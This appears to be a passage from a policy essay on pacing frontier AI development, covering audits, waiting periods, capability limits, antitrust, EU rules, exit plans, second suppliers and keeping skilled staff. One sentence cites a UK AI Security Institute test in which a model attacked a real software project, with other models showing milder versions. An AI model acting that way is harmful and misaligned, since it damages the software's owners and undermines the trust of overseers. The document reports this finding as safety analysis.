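In Gan's model, the Accord doesn't slow the race, because each developer still gains as much by speeding up. If audits lead developers to spend more on safety, they race faster because the danger is lower. The model probably exaggerates this response. With audits, the model's developers spend 25% of their computing power on safety and 75% on research. That leaves none for serving customers, and real companies need the revenue. If audits instead made safety research more productive, faster racing would cancel only 26 to 34%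 of the benefit. So audits could be well worth having even if they don't slow the race.

How much audits find will depend on who pays the auditor, and under the Accord each company hires its own. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and spot-checked their work. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

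### Amodei's waiting period

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a way to pace the most advanced models in general. The speed limit would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This addresses a developer's incentive, which Stix and colleagues described, to keep its best model for its own research.

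Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) took the gap between the two figures as a sign of investor pressure. Anthropic had just listed its shares, which had fallen below their offer price the week before the announcement.

Suppose a new model lets researchers work 1.5 times as fast as the old one, and they need 120 days with the new model to build its successor. While they wait to use the new model, they continue working with the old one, so each day of waiting delays the successor by only a third of a day. A 14-day wait would delay it by about five days, or 4%. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 20 to 30 days, or 17 to 25%.

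The wait also gives testers time to study the model before it influences the next one, but 14 days is short for that too, less than half the 30 days Anthropic allows itself to publish a risk analysis of an internal model. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 km/h, but after reading about the 14 days he revised this to 85 km/h, compared with about 87 km/h from the calculation above.

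Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training for its next models by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its safeguards against misuse. It is moving more than 100 staff to safety and security work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). The company says it has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This is some evidence that a delay can improve safety, though the count doesn't show how serious the issues were. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The day before his announcement, Google DeepMind had attributed the latest gains in its Gemini models to self-improvement. In Gan's model, one developer's restraint achieves only about a quarter of what a rule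 for all developers would, which is a good reason to ask for a law.

### Limits on capability

On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable it becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would agree on a limit and could pass it only after showing that they had adequate safeguards.

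If every developer obeyed such a limit, it would give them a useful incentive to prove their safeguards. They would still race to reach the limit, but the first to prove its safeguards would be the first to pass it. The rule needs a fair judge, because under a lenient one developers would race as before.

An industry-wide limit on AI models also needs a way to measure capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in December that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. He also thought using it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

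Governments could limit the computing power used in training, but they would have to keep lowering the limit. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, it would take about 11,000 in two years at the slow rate and about 28 at the fast one. Any restraint lasting more than a few months would therefore probably need limits on research too. Barnett's plan includes such limits and builds on the treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

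In Gan's model, developers would also slow down if they all published their capability findings at once. Nobody could then get ahead, so their pace would be the same as under a common rule. But foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out, would get the findings too, and so would anyone who wanted to misuse them.

### Capture, China and antitrust

Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies want rules that protect them from competitors. Amodei had already acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic's support for regulation attracts this accusation.

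The charge that safety rules favor large companies applies more to audits than to waiting periods. An audit that costs $20 million a year is a negligible expense for a developer with $20 billion in revenue, but a start-up may not be able to pay for it. A waiting period that applies only to frontier models slows the leaders most and helps smaller companies catch up.

A 75-day wait may also help China catch up. Suppose American developers lead by six months, the wait delays each new generation of their models by 25 days, and Chinese developers don't slow down. The lead would disappear after about seven generations, or nearly three years. Amodei shares this worry, which is one reason he rejects a complete pause. He wants the United States to keep its controls on chip exports while it seeks coordination with China on safety. The delay would shrink the lead less if Chinese developers learn partly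 by copying American models, since they would then slow down too.

A voluntary agreement between companies also carries antitrust risk. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

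Gan notes that US antitrust officials weigh the benefits of some joint research and standard-setting against the harm to competition, so companies may have more room to agree on safety standards than on prices. But customers also lose something when a better model is delayed, and an agreement on the pace of releases could give rivals cover to discuss prices. A limit set by Congress would largely avoid this problem, because companies would be obeying a law rather than making an agreement with each other.

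### Checks before adoption

Adopters can use a new system for a small part of their work first and expand in stages, but this helps only if they decide in advance what result would make them stop. Otherwise, a manager who has promised savings can explain away each bad result.

Medicine has long experience with such rules. In the 1980s, American doctors widely prescribed encainide and flecainide to heart attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats. A large trial stopped using both in 1989, on the advice of its monitoring board, because patients taking them were more than twice as likely to die as patients on a placebo. Doctors had adopted the drugs before the trial, when they could see the improvement in heartbeat but not the increase in deaths.

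Each stage has to be large enough to reveal the fault. An insurer must examine about 30,000 claims to have a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs once in 10,000 claims. An insurer with 1,000 claims a year would need 30 years, but 30 such insurers could do it in one year if they pooled their results. Publishing the results would also help prevent cascades, but a regulator would probably have to require it.

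A rule that requires every competitor to assess risks before adopting a system makes caution less of a disadvantage, since nobody loses customers to a rival that skipped the assessment. The EU's AI Act includes requirements of this kind for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and deciding who gets credit. For example, public bodies would have to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's rights before first using it.

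These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year delay. The European Commission proposed a postponement that November, and negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to move the date to December 2027. The deadline for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, is August 2028.

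The Commission had a fair argument for the delay, because the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. But adoption continues during the delay, and systems already on the market when the duties take effect are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. Sellers therefore have another 16 months to get systems into use under the old rules. The companies that found the rules burdensome also had a stronger motive to lobby than the people the rules would protect.

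### Exit plans

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It requires a firm that buys a technology service for a critical or important function to have a plan for leaving the supplier.

If the insurer with the AI claims system is in the EU, its exit plan must cover the supplier failing, the service getting worse or the contract ending. The insurer must identify alternatives and work out how to recover its data and move the work to another supplier or back in-house. It must be able to do this without interrupting its business, breaking other rules or giving customers a worse service. The contract must require the supplier to keep the service running for a transition period. The insurer must also test the plan and review it regularly.

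Writing an exit plan before signing makes an adopter estimate the cost of removing the system while it can still refuse. The plan may also lower that cost, for example if an insurer's engineers learn that they can't export its prompts and fix the problem early. The adopter pays for staff time and tests, and may pay a higher price for the transition period.

The main gap is that a supervisor may accept an exit plan that only covers switching to another AI supplier. In the earlier example, the insurer could eventually move to another company's model for 6, but withdrawing AI would cost 30. With an approved plan for only the cheaper move, the insurer would still have no staff who could settle a claim without AI. A supervisor could close this gap by asking how the firm would operate if no AI supplier were acceptable.

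DORA is too new to show how well the exit plans it requires work in a crisis, but an earlier case suggests that a plan isn't enough. In April 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers from a system run by its former owner, Lloyds, to a new one. TSB had prepared for years, but up to 1.9 million people lost access to their accounts, and regulators later fined the bank £48.65 million.

### Contracts and second suppliers

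The White House's April 2025 memo on AI purchasing tells US agencies to use their contracts to guard against lock-in. Agencies should ask for terms that let them move data and models to another supplier, require the seller to pass on what its staff know, and make prices clear. The EU's Data Act similarly protects cloud customers against lock-in, and will ban charges for switching between cloud services from January 2027.

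There is some evidence that such rules help buyers. In 1993, American businesses gained the right to keep their toll-free numbers when they changed phone companies. The economist Brian Viard found that, as the change approached, AT&T cut its margins on contracts that included toll-free services. Easier switching can therefore help even customers who stay. It can also encourage adoption, because an agency has less reason to hesitate before signing with a supplier it knows it can leave.

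The Pentagon drew a similar lesson from its dispute with Anthropic. Emil Michael told reporters that relying on one model would have been a mistake even without the dispute, because the model's developer might have fallen behind, according to Vincent. The department now wants to use several models, which takes more work because staff must test each one, get it through security approval and adapt their prompts to it.

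If each of two suppliers has a 5% chance of becoming unavailable in a given year, for unrelated reasons, an adopter that can use either has only a 0.25% chance of losing both. But if there is also a 5% chance that all the leading models share a serious fault, adding a second supplier leaves that chance at 5%. The adopter may even become more confident because the two models agree.

Shared faults are a realistic concern. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of language models in 2025 and found that, on one set of tests, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The attack on a real software project in the UK AI Security Institute's test also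 suggests that models share faults, since other companies' models showed milder forms of the same behaviour.

### Keeping people who can do the work

An adopter can protect itself against a shared fault by keeping people or simpler software that can do the work without AI. It can test this protection by switching the AI off for a day. A practice run would show the insurer that its fraud checks and customer app stop without the AI's summaries, which an exercise on paper could easily miss. If the insurer does this on one working day in 20, and staff can handle a third of the usual claims that day, it loses about 3% of its normal output.

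The best evidence on what to practise comes from aviation. In a study published in 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that their skill at handling the controls was mostly intact, even if they rarely flew by hand. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks that automation usually handled, such as tracking the plane's position without a map display or noticing that an instrument had failed. Insurance staff might remember how to fill in a claim form but struggle to spot a dishonest claim, so practice should include difficult cases.

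The number of experienced staff an organisation needs depends on how quickly it must recover. At the training rate in the earlier example, an insurer that wants to rebuild a team of 100 within three years must keep 34 handlers. If it can wait six years, 12 are enough. At $100,000 each per year, 34 handlers cost $3.4 million a year and 12 cost $1.2 million, less the value of their work settling claims. They should settle some claims, because they will lose their skill if they only wait for an emergency.

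An insurer that keeps 34 handlers will have higher costs than rivals that keep none, and in most years it will see no benefit from the extra spending. A regulator could remove most of that disadvantage by requiring every insurer to keep a minimum number, and customers would pay for the protection through slightly higher premiums.
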